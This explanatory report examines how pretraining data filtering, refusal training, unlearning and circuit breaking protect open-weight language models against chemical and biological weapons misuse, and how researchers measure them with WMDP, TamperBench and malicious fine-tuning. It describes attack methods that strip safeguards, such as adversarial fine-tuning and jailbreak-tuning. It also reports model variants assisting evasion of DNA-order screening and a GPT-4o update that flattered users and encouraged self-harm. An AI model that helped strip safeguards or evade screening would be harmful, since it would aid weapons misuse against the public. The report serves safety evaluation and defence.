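# How pretraining and post-training safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse interact in open-weight models

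## What are the training-stage safeguards, and why does open release change what they must do?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer adjusts during training. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model, while others release open-weight models, whose weights are published so that anyone can download, run and modify them. Language models learn from vast collections of text, including scientific literature, and some of what they learn could help a person make, obtain or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. To prevent such misuse, a developer can remove the relevant text from the data before training, and can later train the model to refuse certain requests or suppress what it knows. These measures might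 strengthen, duplicate or interfere with each other. How they interact is a pressing question for open-weight models because little else protects against misuse once the weights are public.

The worry is most concrete in biology. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) collects warnings that three leading developers issued in 2025. Google DeepMind wrote that revisions of Gemini 2.5 Pro over the next few months could reach the company's critical level for helping novices. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain or produce CBRN weapons. OpenAI decided, as a precaution, to treat ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry. Test scores have risen since. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risk, reports in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that OpenAI's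 flagship model of November 2026 scored about 61% on a test of difficult virology questions, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. That score excludes questions the model refused, so it measures the model's ability rather than the help an ordinary customer would get. It also does not show that a novice with the model could build a weapon, which takes more than correct answers. Still, the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* observes that developers, in their own reports, and risk teams at government institutes in Britain and the United States now treat a major AI-enabled biological or chemical attack as a credible concern.

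### The stages of training and the safeguards that belong to them

Training begins with pretraining, the longest stage, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Annealing, or midtraining, is a shorter stage at the end of pretraining in which developers raise the share of high-quality and specialist text. Post-training covers later training that shapes behaviour, such as teaching the model to follow instructions. O'Brien and colleagues trained their experimental models, which are small by current standards at 6.9 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in pretraining and 50 billion in annealing, whereas commercial developers use trillions of tokens.

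Developers filter data for pretraining and annealing by removing selected documents or tokens from the corpus before the model learns from them. Annealing needs its own filter, because adding concentrated, unfiltered scientific text at that stage may put back what the first filter removed. Some evidence favors filtering this early. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies indicating that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, and others indicating that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it. The drawback is that a developer may not discover that a filter failed until the end of a long training run, and may then have to train the model again from the beginning.

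Developers apply post-training safeguards to an existing model, so they can test and revise them far more quickly than pretraining safeguards. Refusal training teaches the model to decline certain requests. Unlearning goes further and tries to remove or suppress the knowledge itself. One widely studied method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text, toward a random vector when the text covers an unwanted topic. Circuit breaking redirects the activations on harmful text so that the model cannot process that text normally. Some of these methods add latent adversarial training, which trains the model to behave safely while the trainer perturbs its activations to make it misbehave.

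### What open release takes away

A company that serves a closed model has further safeguards outside the model. It can run classifiers, smaller programs that screen what users type and what the model answers. It can also check customers' identities, watch for patterns of abuse, ban accounts, and patch or withdraw the model.

The tests of GPT-6.2 Astra show how much a model's safety can depend on these outer layers. One SecureBio benchmark measures whether a model will help users evade the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. With OpenAI's biological classifiers switched off, an early variant of the model refused only 2.1% of the requests, although it sometimes substituted a harmless sequence for the dangerous one before it went on helping. Every variant tested with the full production safeguards refused all of them, because the classifiers blocked what the model itself did not refuse.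 After SecureBio reported the weakness, OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every request even without the classifiers. If OpenAI had published the early variant's weights, the 2.1% refusal rate would have been nearly all the protection the model offered on that task, and OpenAI could not have replaced the copies already in circulation.

Someone who runs a model on their own hardware can leave the classifiers out. The developer cannot see what that person does with the model and has no account to close. The developer also cannot withdraw the model, as Casper and colleagues illustrate with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, and the company went back to the previous one. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users were downloading more than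 three million times a month. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write that a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never reverse that decision. A corrected version protects only the downstream users who choose to install it.

Open release also lets users change the model's weights, which customers of a closed model can do only in part, if at all. In adversarial fine-tuning, a user trains the model further to restore or add an unwanted capability. Benign fine-tuning, for an ordinary purpose such as adapting a model to a company's documents, can weaken safeguards by accident. Casper and colleagues point to thousands of open-weight text models that users have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. A user who removes a model's safeguards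 can publish the result, so others can use it without repeating the work.

Tse and colleagues note that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which for now concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. But once someone shares a model with its safeguards removed, others can use it without doing the fine-tuning themselves. The hardware needed to run a model of a given capability also becomes easier to obtain over time. An August 2025 analysis listed on the *Open-weight models* page of Epoch AI, a research group, found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year.

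These conditions change what a training-stage safeguard has to withstand. Refusal training in a closed model has to withstand clever prompts, with classifiers to catch some of what gets through, whereas in an open-weight model it has to withstand a person who can retrain the model for as long as they like. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, and conclude that developers can only hope to make the work sufficiently onerous. The useful measure is therefore how much training data, computation or money is needed to bring the safeguarded model back to the performance of an unprotected one.

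Keeping every capable model closed would avoid the difficulty but lose the benefits of open weights, which let outside researchers check a developer's claims and do safety research that needs direct access to the parameters, and let hospitals or governments keep sensitive data on their own premises. Open-weight models are also already close behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared scores on a common index of general capability on 3 December 2026. The best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the level the best publicly available closed model had reached 93 days earlier, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own index, put the average lag since January 2026 at four months, roughly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2026 it found a longer lag, six to seven months, in cyber capabilities.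 None of these figures measures biology, and developers may hold stronger models in private. But if biological knowledge follows the general pattern, open-weight models will reach the virology scores of today's closed models some time in 2027.

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes the lag in cyber capabilities as time for defenders to prepare by using the best closed systems before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards. On that view, safeguards that survive in open weights would give defenders more time, even if someone eventually defeats them.

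### What a model knows and what it is disposed to do

Safeguards in the weights can act on a model's knowledge or its disposition. Knowledge is the information and skill the model can use when nothing restrains it. Disposition is whether it tends to answer a given request, refuse it, or answer in part. SecureBio's tests separate the two because they compared several variants built on the same underlying model. On the DNA-screening benchmark, the updated variant refused every request with the classifiers off. A variant that OpenAI had prepared without any biological safeguards refused none and scored 69.8%, so the two variants differed only in their disposition to use an ability the underlying model already had.

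Refusal training changes how a model responds to harmful requests, while filtering training data mainly limits what it knows. The evidence that Casper and colleagues review suggests that filtering can build durable safeguards when it removes text about entire fields of science or engineering, but not when it is used to shape simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or the refusal of harmful requests. Unlearning is harder to classify because, although it targets knowledge, a model that fails a test afterward may still contain the information and merely be unable to express it. Further training helps to check this. If a small amount brings the answers back, especially if the new training text does not contain them, the information was still in the weights.

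Researchers had reason to expect that outcome. In 2023, Jain and colleagues reported, in a passage that O'Brien and colleagues quote at the start of their paper, that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities. It typically adds a thin "wrapper" over those capabilities, "creating the illusion that they have been modified". Further training on a task that needs a hidden capability then revives it with little data.

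Later work on larger models and purpose-built safeguards is largely consistent with this. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed attempts to make models tamper-resistant and found that attackers could consistently undo existing techniques with several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer. In their own experiments, they fine-tuned several models on WikiText, a collection of encyclopaedia articles that served as ordinary, non-biological training text. The models protected by circuit breaking soon regained their performance on questions about biology related to weapons, but the models trained on filtered data did not improve. If the articles had taught this biology, the filtered models would have learned it too, so circuit breaking must have left much of the knowledge in place.

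The wrapper finding describes a tendency, so some future method might still truly erase knowledge after pretraining. If a little fine-tuning mostly covers or uncovers what pretraining has built, then someone attacking a filtered model has a harder job, because they must teach the model a subject it never learned.

However, a model that lacks dangerous knowledge may still be able to explain and apply a scientific paper that a user pastes into the prompt, or material it retrieves through a connected search engine. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could do this. In these cases the model's disposition to refuse matters again, as does any measure that disrupts its processing of harmful text.

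### Three ways in which two safeguards can relate

Two safeguards reinforce each other when they protect more together than the sum of their separate effects. This can happen when each closes a different route to the same harm. Suppose that filtering keeps the model from learning the necessary facts, and circuit breaking stops it from using facts that the user supplies. An attacker who can use either route loses little when only one is closed, so each safeguard adds more protection when the other is in place.

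Filtering and unlearning overlap when they target the same knowledge. If filtering has already reduced a model's accuracy on a hazardous subject to the level of guessing, unlearning has almost nothing left to remove, and a test of that knowledge will show no benefit from adding it. Unlearning may still be worth adding in case the filter missed some documents.

Pretraining filtering and refusal training undermine each other when one makes the other less effective. Refusal training depends on the model telling dangerous requests from harmless ones, and a model that has never met a hazardous subject might fail to recognise a question about it. Filtering would then make the model less likely to refuse a user who supplied the missing facts. This is a conjecture that only experiments can settle.

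How much circuit breaking adds to pretraining data filtering depends on the attack. In experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, adding it to filtered models changed little on plain questions. When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, filtered models answered well unless they also had circuit breaking. When the researchers fine-tuned the models and then supplied the passage, every combination of defences they tried failed.

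## How is misuse risk measured in an open-weight model, and how can a test show that two safeguards reinforce each other?

Researchers measure misuse risk indirectly, because they cannot have people try to build weapons. They test what a model knows about subjects close to weapons work, then attack the model to see how much of that knowledge they can recover. For the first step, many use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as a set of 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity. It has no radiological or nuclear questions, so a WMDP result covers at most two of the four CBRN categories.

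### What WMDP covers

The biology questions fall into six categories: dual-use virology, the history and methods of bioterrorism, reverse genetics (reconstructing viruses from genetic material), research that makes pathogens more transmissible or virulent, viral vectors (viruses that carry genes into cells, as in gene therapy), and ways of obtaining materials. The chemistry questions cover procurement, synthesis, purification, and deployment.

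Li and colleagues collected questions about precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous information, rather than the hazardous information itself. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the team removed any that the experts flagged as sensitive. They kept 122 of the removed biology questions as a private test. Two models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, which is fair evidence that the public score tracks knowledge of more dangerous facts. This evidence covers only recall, in two models, with an early version of one unlearning method.

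According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine its facts into the steps that a weapon requires. The conclusion about low scores holds only if they come from missing knowledge rather than suppressed knowledge.

Current open-weight models do well on WMDP. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a coding model, reports that Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b score about 86% on biology, and that all four models it compares score between 65% and 77% on chemistry. WMDP therefore no longer separates strong models well, but it remains useful for testing safeguards, which are meant to lower scores towards the 25% expected from random guessing.

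### The shortcut problem and two repairs

A model can answer many of the biology questions correctly without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and that three language models given the options without the questions chose correctly between 50% and 55% of the time. Such shortcuts hide the effect of a safeguard, because a filter could remove every relevant fact from a model and the model might still score in the forties and appear to know some of the material.

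O'Brien and colleagues made two repaired versions. For the first, they removed the 405 questions that all three models had guessed correctly from the options alone, which left 868 multiple-choice questions. For the second, they dropped 197 questions that make no sense without visible options, such as those with "all of the above" among the answers, and scored the remaining 1,076 without showing the options. The tester feeds the model the question followed by each candidate answer in turn, and computes the average log-probability per token:

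score(*a*) = (1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(*aᵢ* | question, *a₁* … *aᵢ₋₁*)

Here *a* is a candidate answer of *n* tokens. The candidate with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Dividing by *n* keeps long answers from losing simply because they contain more tokens. The model processes each candidate separately, so it cannot compare them and choose the one that differs most from the rest.

The repairs lower scores considerably. The team's unprotected model scored 53% on the full biology set, 43% on the 868 questions and 36% on the 1,076. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a stronger model of similar size, scored 72%, 65% and 46% on the same three sets.

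However, removing the 405 questions only partly repairs the multiple-choice test. The best of the three guessing models got about 696 of the original 1,273 questions right without reading them, so it would still get about 291 of the remaining 868 right, or 34%. Some of that may be real knowledge, since a biologist can sometimes spot the one true statement among four. But a model that knows nothing useful could well score several points above 25% on this version, so accepting only 25% as proof of ignorance would be too strict a test of the safeguard.

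The filter might also have lowered scores by removing practice material along with the biology, leaving the model unfamiliar with multiple-choice tests. O'Brien and colleagues checked this by training a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 more exam-style documents, screened with the same filter. Both models gained only about two points, so unfamiliarity with the test format does not explain the gap between them.

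Whether a suppressed model appears to know something can depend on the format of the test. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) used harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, such as capital cities, and trained a model until it refused all 159 of their test questions. They then showed it one candidate answer at a time and compared how strongly it leaned towards "yes" or "no". When the right answer was among the candidates, the model picked it 91% of the time, against 96% for the untouched model. This shows that the refusing model had kept the facts, although an attacker would have gained little here. The candidates came from a weaker model, whose own top answers were right slightly more often over the whole set than the refusing model's picks.

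Proud and Fram accordingly define success by the worst case. In slightly simplified form, a safeguarded model θ passes if

max over *a*, *f* of *M_f*(*a*(θ)) ≤ τ, while Δ*U* ≤ ε

where *a* is any attack within a stated budget, *f* any question format, *M_f* the score on the unwanted subject in that format, and Δ*U* the damage to skills that the model should keep. The developer chooses the limits τ and ε. Nobody can run every attack in every format, so a real test only approximates the maximum from below.

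### Attacks as tests

Each family of attacks exposes a different way in which a model can look safe without being safe.

Prompting attacks do not change a model's weights. A tester may put worked examples before the question (O'Brien and colleagues used 16 question-and-answer pairs) or have a program search for a string of characters that makes the model answer. If a prompt brings out the answers, the model had the knowledge and the safeguard only limited when the model used it. If no prompt does, the tester has still learned little about the misuse risk of an open-weight model, because users can also retrain it. In an early version of their paper, Li and colleagues attacked a model treated with CUT, a forerunner of RMU. An automated search extracted the answers from the untreated model in under 50 steps, but produced only gibberish from the treated one after 2,500 steps and seven hours.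 The paper acknowledges, however, that the method does not stop people from retraining an open model to relearn the material.

In other tests, the tester perturbs the model's activations while it processes a question. This can bypass a safeguard that stops the model's knowledge from reaching the output, but the results can be misleading. O'Brien and colleagues found these attacks surprisingly effective on their filtered models, but only when the answer options were visible. They suspect that the perturbation made the models better at guessing on multiple-choice questions.

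Benign fine-tuning can bring back only knowledge that was already in the weights, since its text does not contain the relevant facts.

Adversarial fine-tuning is the test that most directly imitates a determined attacker, but its results are the hardest to interpret, because the training text can both uncover knowledge the model already had and teach it new facts. The speed of recovery helps to distinguish the two. Proud and Fram used unlearning to remove a model's ability to write Perl, a programming language. In all five models where this worked without measurable damage to neighbouring skills, eight training examples restored at least half of the lost performance. Eight examples cannot teach a programming language, so the models must have kept most of the skill. Slow recovery over thousands of steps looks more like learning from scratch.

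Open-book questions test whether a model can use hazardous information that it did not learn in training. O'Brien and colleagues used another model to write 1,000 questions from biology paper abstracts, then asked each question with and without the abstract. The difference between the two scores shows how much performance a user could recover by pasting in a paper.

A safeguard hardened against one family of attacks may fail against another. Proud and Fram trained models to keep refusing even when an attacker deletes the internal direction that carries refusal. The models still refused at least 89% of the time under that attack, but eight steps of adversarial fine-tuning removed the refusals.

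The numerical precision of a model's weights can distort a test result. Weights are usually more precise during training than in the released file, and rounding erases very small changes. In one of Proud and Fram's gentlest attacks, 82% of the apparent recovery disappeared when they ran the model at the lower precision at which developers usually serve models. Stronger attacks kept nearly all of their gains, so rounding does not defend against them. Testers should therefore measure the model in the form in which people will use it.

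### TamperBench

Until recently, each team chose its own attacks. O'Brien and colleagues list ten earlier studies that tried to recover dual-use biology knowledge by fine-tuning, and the longest attack in each ranged from 8 to 3,000 training steps. A defence reported to resist fine-tuning in one study might therefore have failed against the longer attacks in another.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against the same nine attacks. Two attacks fine-tune the model on benign material, six fine-tune it on harmful material in different ways, and one perturbs its internal representations. For each model and attack, *TamperBench* tried 40 configurations and kept the most damaging one, as a patient attacker would. A grading program then scored the model's replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were.

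The team also counted a configuration only if the model lost no more than 10% of its previous score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without this rule, the search favoured attacks that severely damaged the model's general abilities. One version of Qwen3-8B became highly compliant, but its general score fell from 59% to 18%, so it would be a poor assistant to anyone.

All 21 models failed, each with a worst-case harmfulness score above 0.74. They included five variants of Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened. Jailbreak-tuning, which trains the model on harmful requests combined with the kind of tricks people use in jailbreak prompts, was the most damaging attack for 14 models. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning was close behind, and benign fine-tuning also raised harmfulness scores. One hardened variant lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but its general score before any attack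 was 0.18, compared with about 0.45 for the unhardened model.

A further experiment shows that a defence can appear to work against a weak attack but fail against a stronger one. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster against a deliberately weak attack of at most 64 steps with 2% harmful data. On one model, Booster cut the harmfulness score after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. After the full-strength attack, the harmfulness score was at least 0.82 for every version of the two defences in this experiment.

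TamperBench tests whether models keep refusing harmful requests, and it leaves safeguards that rely on the model lacking dangerous knowledge to future work. Its grading rewards specific and convincing answers whether or not they are correct, so a model that knows no virology could score as harmful by making up fluent answers. Judging data filtering and refusal training together therefore requires both a measure of willingness, such as TamperBench, and a measure of knowledge, such as WMDP. Most of the models TamperBench covers have 8 billion parameters or fewer, although three preliminary attacks on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters succeeded about as well.

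### How to count the cost of recovery

Researchers count the cost of recovery in several ways, and the choice can change which safeguard looks best.

One measure is the model's loss on text about the unwanted subject. Loss is the average surprise at each token, −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*xᵢ* | *x₁* … *xᵢ₋₁*) for a text of *N* tokens, and it falls as the model predicts the text better. Recovery can then be measured by how much fine-tuning it takes to bring the safeguarded model's loss on unseen text from the subject down to the unprotected model's. Unlike a multiple-choice score, loss has no floor set by random guessing and no answer options to exploit, so it can register small differences that such a score misses. But most tokens in a scientific paper are ordinary words, so a model may lower its loss by learning the style of virology papers long before it learns their content.

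Another way is to fix the budget and report benchmark accuracy at the end. O'Brien and colleagues did this with attacks of up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The result is easy to read, but it depends on where the tester stops. Two safeguards that look equal after 10,000 steps may have differed widely after 500. The reverse approach fixes a level of accuracy and counts the steps needed to reach it. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports training steps this way for the biology part of WMDP, along with final accuracy and the variation over three runs. *DETER* (2026), a study of suppression during pretraining, also ranks safeguards by how hard it is to teach a model the subject through fine-tuning.

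Testers can also express the attack's length as a share of the pretraining tokens, which makes models of different sizes easier to compare. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained on 550 billion tokens, and their longest attack used about 0.055% as many. If a safeguard held until the share approached 100%, the attacker would be no better off than someone training a model from scratch, but no published result comes near that.

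Monetary cost is the measure closest to what an attacker cares about, but it is also the least settled. The longest attack by O'Brien and colleagues took 17 hours on two data-centre processors, which would cost about $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour. Casper and colleagues put the cost of thousands of training steps at perhaps tens of dollars. Computing time is therefore hardly a barrier at this scale. O'Brien and colleagues place more hope in the cost of good training text. They estimate that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars, plus expert time, on a collection comparable to WMDP's, whose questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to make. Casper and colleagues think it is unclear whether data is a real bottleneck.

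Robustness gains reported as multiples need particular caution because they don't show the baseline. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) summarises the result of O'Brien and colleagues as a tenfold gain in robustness over the best post-training safeguards. If those safeguards withstood only a few hundred training steps, a tenfold gain would still mean only a few thousand.

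### Malicious fine-tuning as a worst-case estimate

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers fine-tune a model for misuse before releasing its weights, to estimate how dangerous a capable attacker could make it. OpenAI used this method, called malicious fine-tuning, on gpt-oss.

A developer can measure misuse risk by first training the model to stop refusing, then training it to be as capable as possible in a dangerous field, with specialist data and useful tools. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch. For biology, they trained the model to solve problems while browsing the web.

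Testing only the released version of an open-weight model can badly understate its misuse risk. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, gpt-oss scored zero because it had been trained to refuse them. After malicious fine-tuning, it scored above the human experts.

The developer then compares the attacked model with those people can already download, since releasing a model adds little risk if equally capable ones are available. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison was uneven. They did not give the other open models the same treatment, and so underestimated how capable those could become. The "worst case" is also only the worst that one team achieved with one approach, and a better attack might exist. Even so, this is a much harder test than most developers attempt. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose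 developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

Malicious fine-tuning estimates the risk of a finished model with all its safeguards in place, but it doesn't show how much each safeguard contributes. If a model with filtered pretraining data and refusal training resists the attack, the reason may be the filtering alone, the refusal training alone, or the model's lack of dangerous capability to begin with.

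### Four models and one subtraction

To find out what each safeguard contributes, a tester needs four versions of the same model: one with no safeguard, one with safeguard A, one with safeguard B, and one with both. Everything else should be equal, including the attacker's effort. The attacker should be free to find the best attack on each version, because an attack designed for A alone may make the combination look stronger than it is. O'Brien and colleagues built all four versions, with filtering as A and circuit breaking as B.

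Let *acc* stand for accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge. Each safeguard's effect is the reduction it causes compared with the unprotected model, and the interaction is the joint reduction minus the sum of the separate reductions:

interaction = [*acc*(none) − *acc*(both)] − {[*acc*(none) − *acc*(A)] + [*acc*(none) − *acc*(B)]}

A positive result means reinforcement, zero means that the effects simply add up, and a negative result means overlap or interference.

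In an invented example, a model scores 50% with no safeguards, 30% with safeguard A, 28% with safeguard B and 26% with both, where chance is 25%. The safeguards reduce the score by 20 and 22 points separately and by 24 points together, so the interaction is 24 − (20 + 22) = −18 points. The two safeguards therefore appear to undermine each other badly.

But the negative interaction reflects the floor of the test. A model that knows nothing scores about 25%, so the two safeguards together could hardly have lowered the score further. For their effects to add up, the model with both would have had to score 8%. Even the largest possible joint reduction, 25 points, would have given an interaction of −17. If the safeguards really undermined each other, the model with both would score higher than the model with only one, which here means above 28%.

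The floor is easier to see in proportions than in points. Of the 25 points by which the unprotected model beats chance, A leaves 5, or 20%, and B leaves 3, or 12%. If each safeguard removed its usual share of what the other left, 2.4% of the 25 points would remain, and the score would be 25.6%. The invented result of 26% is very close to that. The same four numbers can look like strong interference on one scale and independence on the other, so a tester should choose the scale before seeing the results.

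Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. On a test of 868 questions, each of these scores has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The interaction is calculated from four scores, so its 95% margin of error is about six points either way if the errors are independent. Comparing the models question by question would narrow this margin, but it would not account for random variation between pretraining runs, which few teams can afford to repeat.

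If scores are at the floor, the tester needs a stronger attack. Suppose that, after a moderate fine-tuning attack, the same four models scored 50%, 44%, 40% and 28% (again invented). The reductions would be 6, 10 and 22 points, giving an interaction of +6 (22 − 6 − 10). An attack can also be too strong. When O'Brien and colleagues combined fine-tuning with open-book questions, every defence failed, so the test could not rank them. A tester therefore needs results at several attack strengths, from mild to overwhelming.

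Another approach holds the level of protection fixed and measures how much weaker one safeguard can be when the other is present. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* reports that a defence against retraining worked at a lower strength if the model had first gone through unlearning, and calls the combination clearly beneficial. Needing less strength is a practical gain, particularly if high strength damages the model. But this would also happen if the two effects merely added up, so it does not demonstrate reinforcement.

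A single test can miss reinforcement entirely when the two safeguards block different routes to misuse. In the table below, which uses invented scores, safeguard A is a filter and safeguard B only stops the model from using passages in the prompt.

| Version | Closed-book accuracy | Open-book accuracy | Attacker's better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| A only | 25% | 80% | 80% |
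| B only | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| Both | 25% | 30% | 30% |

The interaction is zero in the closed-book column, because B adds nothing to A, and in the open-book column, because A adds nothing to B. But an attacker will take whichever route works better. In the last column, A alone achieves nothing, B alone achieves 30 points, and the two together achieve 50, an interaction of +20. This is the strongest reason to judge combinations by the worst case, as Proud and Fram do. The calculation assumes that a correct answer is worth the same to the attacker in both tests, which is doubtful if the open-book attacker had to find the right paper first.

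The test should also measure how much harmless knowledge the model loses in each of the same four cells. O'Brien and colleagues tested general knowledge separately from high-school and college biology, the subjects that safeguards are most likely to damage by accident. The loss might be tolerable with either safeguard alone but too large with both.

### What questions and answers leave out

Making a weapon takes planning, practical laboratory skill, and the ability to work out why an experiment failed. A model can recall facts about all of these and still give poor guidance. WMDP includes some questions about laboratory troubleshooting, but a model only has to choose among four answers.

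Newer biology tests more closely resemble the actual work. Wallace and colleagues had models find mistakes in laboratory protocols, troubleshoot unexpected results, supply the tacit knowledge that scientists seldom write down, and write long answers about planning an attack. Where they could, they compared the models with human experts, which makes a score easier to interpret than "60% correct" alone. gpt-oss did very well on written questions but remained below the experts at finding errors in protocols, even after training aimed at that task, a gap that a multiple-choice test would have missed. They also used WMDP's biology and chemistry questions as training material, so a high WMDP score afterward would have revealed little about the model.

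Search tools make a model's ignorance harder to measure, although O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search engine without the model. Human experts search their own field better than novices do, and Casper and colleagues think it plausible that models that know a field have a similar advantage over models that don't, though they knew of no direct test in large models. If the advantage is real, closed-book tests understate how much filtering protects, and open-book tests, which give the model the right passage, understate it even more.

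The richer tests need models that can follow instructions, use tools and carry out long tasks. O'Brien and colleagues' models cannot do this, because the team left out instruction training and aimed for only about 50% on the biology part of WMDP. To run these tests on all four cells, a developer would have to pretrain a capable model twice, once on filtered and once on unfiltered data.

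## What does filtering the pretraining data achieve by itself?

O'Brien and colleagues have given the fullest public account of a pretraining filter for hazardous knowledge, and they released the models others need to check it. Several large developers had mentioned such filters by August 2025, when the study first appeared, but none had explained precisely what they removed, how much they removed, or how they judged whether the filter worked.

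### How the filter works

The filter has two stages. The first checks every document against a list of 6,178 keywords, and the second uses more compute but checks only the documents the first flags. To make the list, O'Brien and colleagues used a large language model to search about 15,000 papers on biology close to weapons work for scientific terms that seldom appear in ordinary text. They then used the model to recheck each term's relevance to biological risk, and dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers. A document with fewer than two keywords stays in the corpus without further review, which is the case for about 92% of the 410 million pretraining documents.

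The other documents can go to a classifier, a small language model that the team trained on about 198,000 labelled examples. Besides scientific papers, these included web pages and papers rewritten as lectures, exams or articles, because hazardous knowledge does not appear only in papers. The classifier scores a long document in pieces, and the whole document is removed if any piece scores above the threshold. The team set the threshold low, at about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, because it preferred losing harmless text to keeping hazardous text. A variant with a threshold of 0.5 removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents.

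O'Brien and colleagues focus on two versions of the filter. The strong filter removes every document the keywords flag, without using the classifier. It removed 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of annealing documents. The weak filter treats pretraining documents the same way but sends flagged annealing documents to the classifier, which cleared nearly half of them, so it removed 4.96% of annealing documents. Every model still trained on 550 billion tokens because the team replaced the removed documents with cleared or repeated text.

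Annealing needs its own filter because about 30% of its tokens came from academic sources, mainly research papers, whereas the pretraining text came from general web pages. O'Brien and colleagues do not report a model with filtered pretraining and unfiltered annealing, so their results do not show how much knowledge unfiltered annealing would have restored. A late filter also cannot replace an early one. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford found, with smaller models, that waiting until 40% of the way through training made filtering about ten times less effective.

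The whole filtering pipeline, with the classifier at both stages, used 0.83% as much computation as training the model. About two-thirds of that went into preparing the classifier's examples and labels, which a developer could reuse for a larger model. Filtering probably took a larger share of machine time. It ran for about a day and a half on 80 data-centre processors, which is 2,880 processor-hours if the team reserved all of them throughout, compared with about 15,600 processor-hours for training. Still, the extra computation is unlikely to deter a developer who can afford to pretrain a model.

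The accuracy of the filter is harder to establish. On scientific papers and rewritten versions of them, the keyword list caught 98% of the documents it should have caught, although 42% of those it flagged were harmless. O'Brien and colleagues report a similar catch rate after adding ordinary web pages to the test, but they drew those pages from documents the keywords had already flagged, so the test could not reveal hazardous web pages that the list missed. The trained models' limited knowledge of the hazardous material is better evidence that little of it got through.

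### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues trained a model for each combination of filters. The first two score columns below use the repaired versions of the WMDP biology test, and the last two measure general ability. MMLU is an exam covering 57 subjects, and the final column averages the MMLU score with scores from three tests of common sense and text completion.

| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | WMDP biology, 868 questions with options | WMDP biology, 1,076 questions without options | MMLU | General average |
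|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Keywords | Keywords (strong filter) | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Keywords | Keywords and classifier (weak filter) | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

On the questions without visible options, all four filtered models scored within two percentage points of the 25% expected from guessing. The standard error is about 1.3 points, so none of the models showed clear knowledge of the tested material. They scored higher with visible options, at 34% to 37%, but a model can reach about 34% on that version by guessing from the options alone, so these scores are weak evidence that any knowledge remained.

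However, even the unfiltered model had little hazardous knowledge. When it was not shown the answer options, it scored only 11 points above chance, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size with far more training, scored 21 points above. A stronger model learns more from each document, so it might gain measurable hazardous knowledge from the small fraction of text that a filter misses, even if a weaker model does not.

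Filtering did little damage to general ability. The weak filter left the MMLU score almost unchanged, and the strong filter lowered it by less than two points. The apparent gain in the weakly filtered model's average score on general tests comes almost entirely from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The LAMBADA score also rose by eight to ten points when the team gave both filtered and unfiltered models extra training on exam-style questions, so it is too unstable to show that filtering improves a model.

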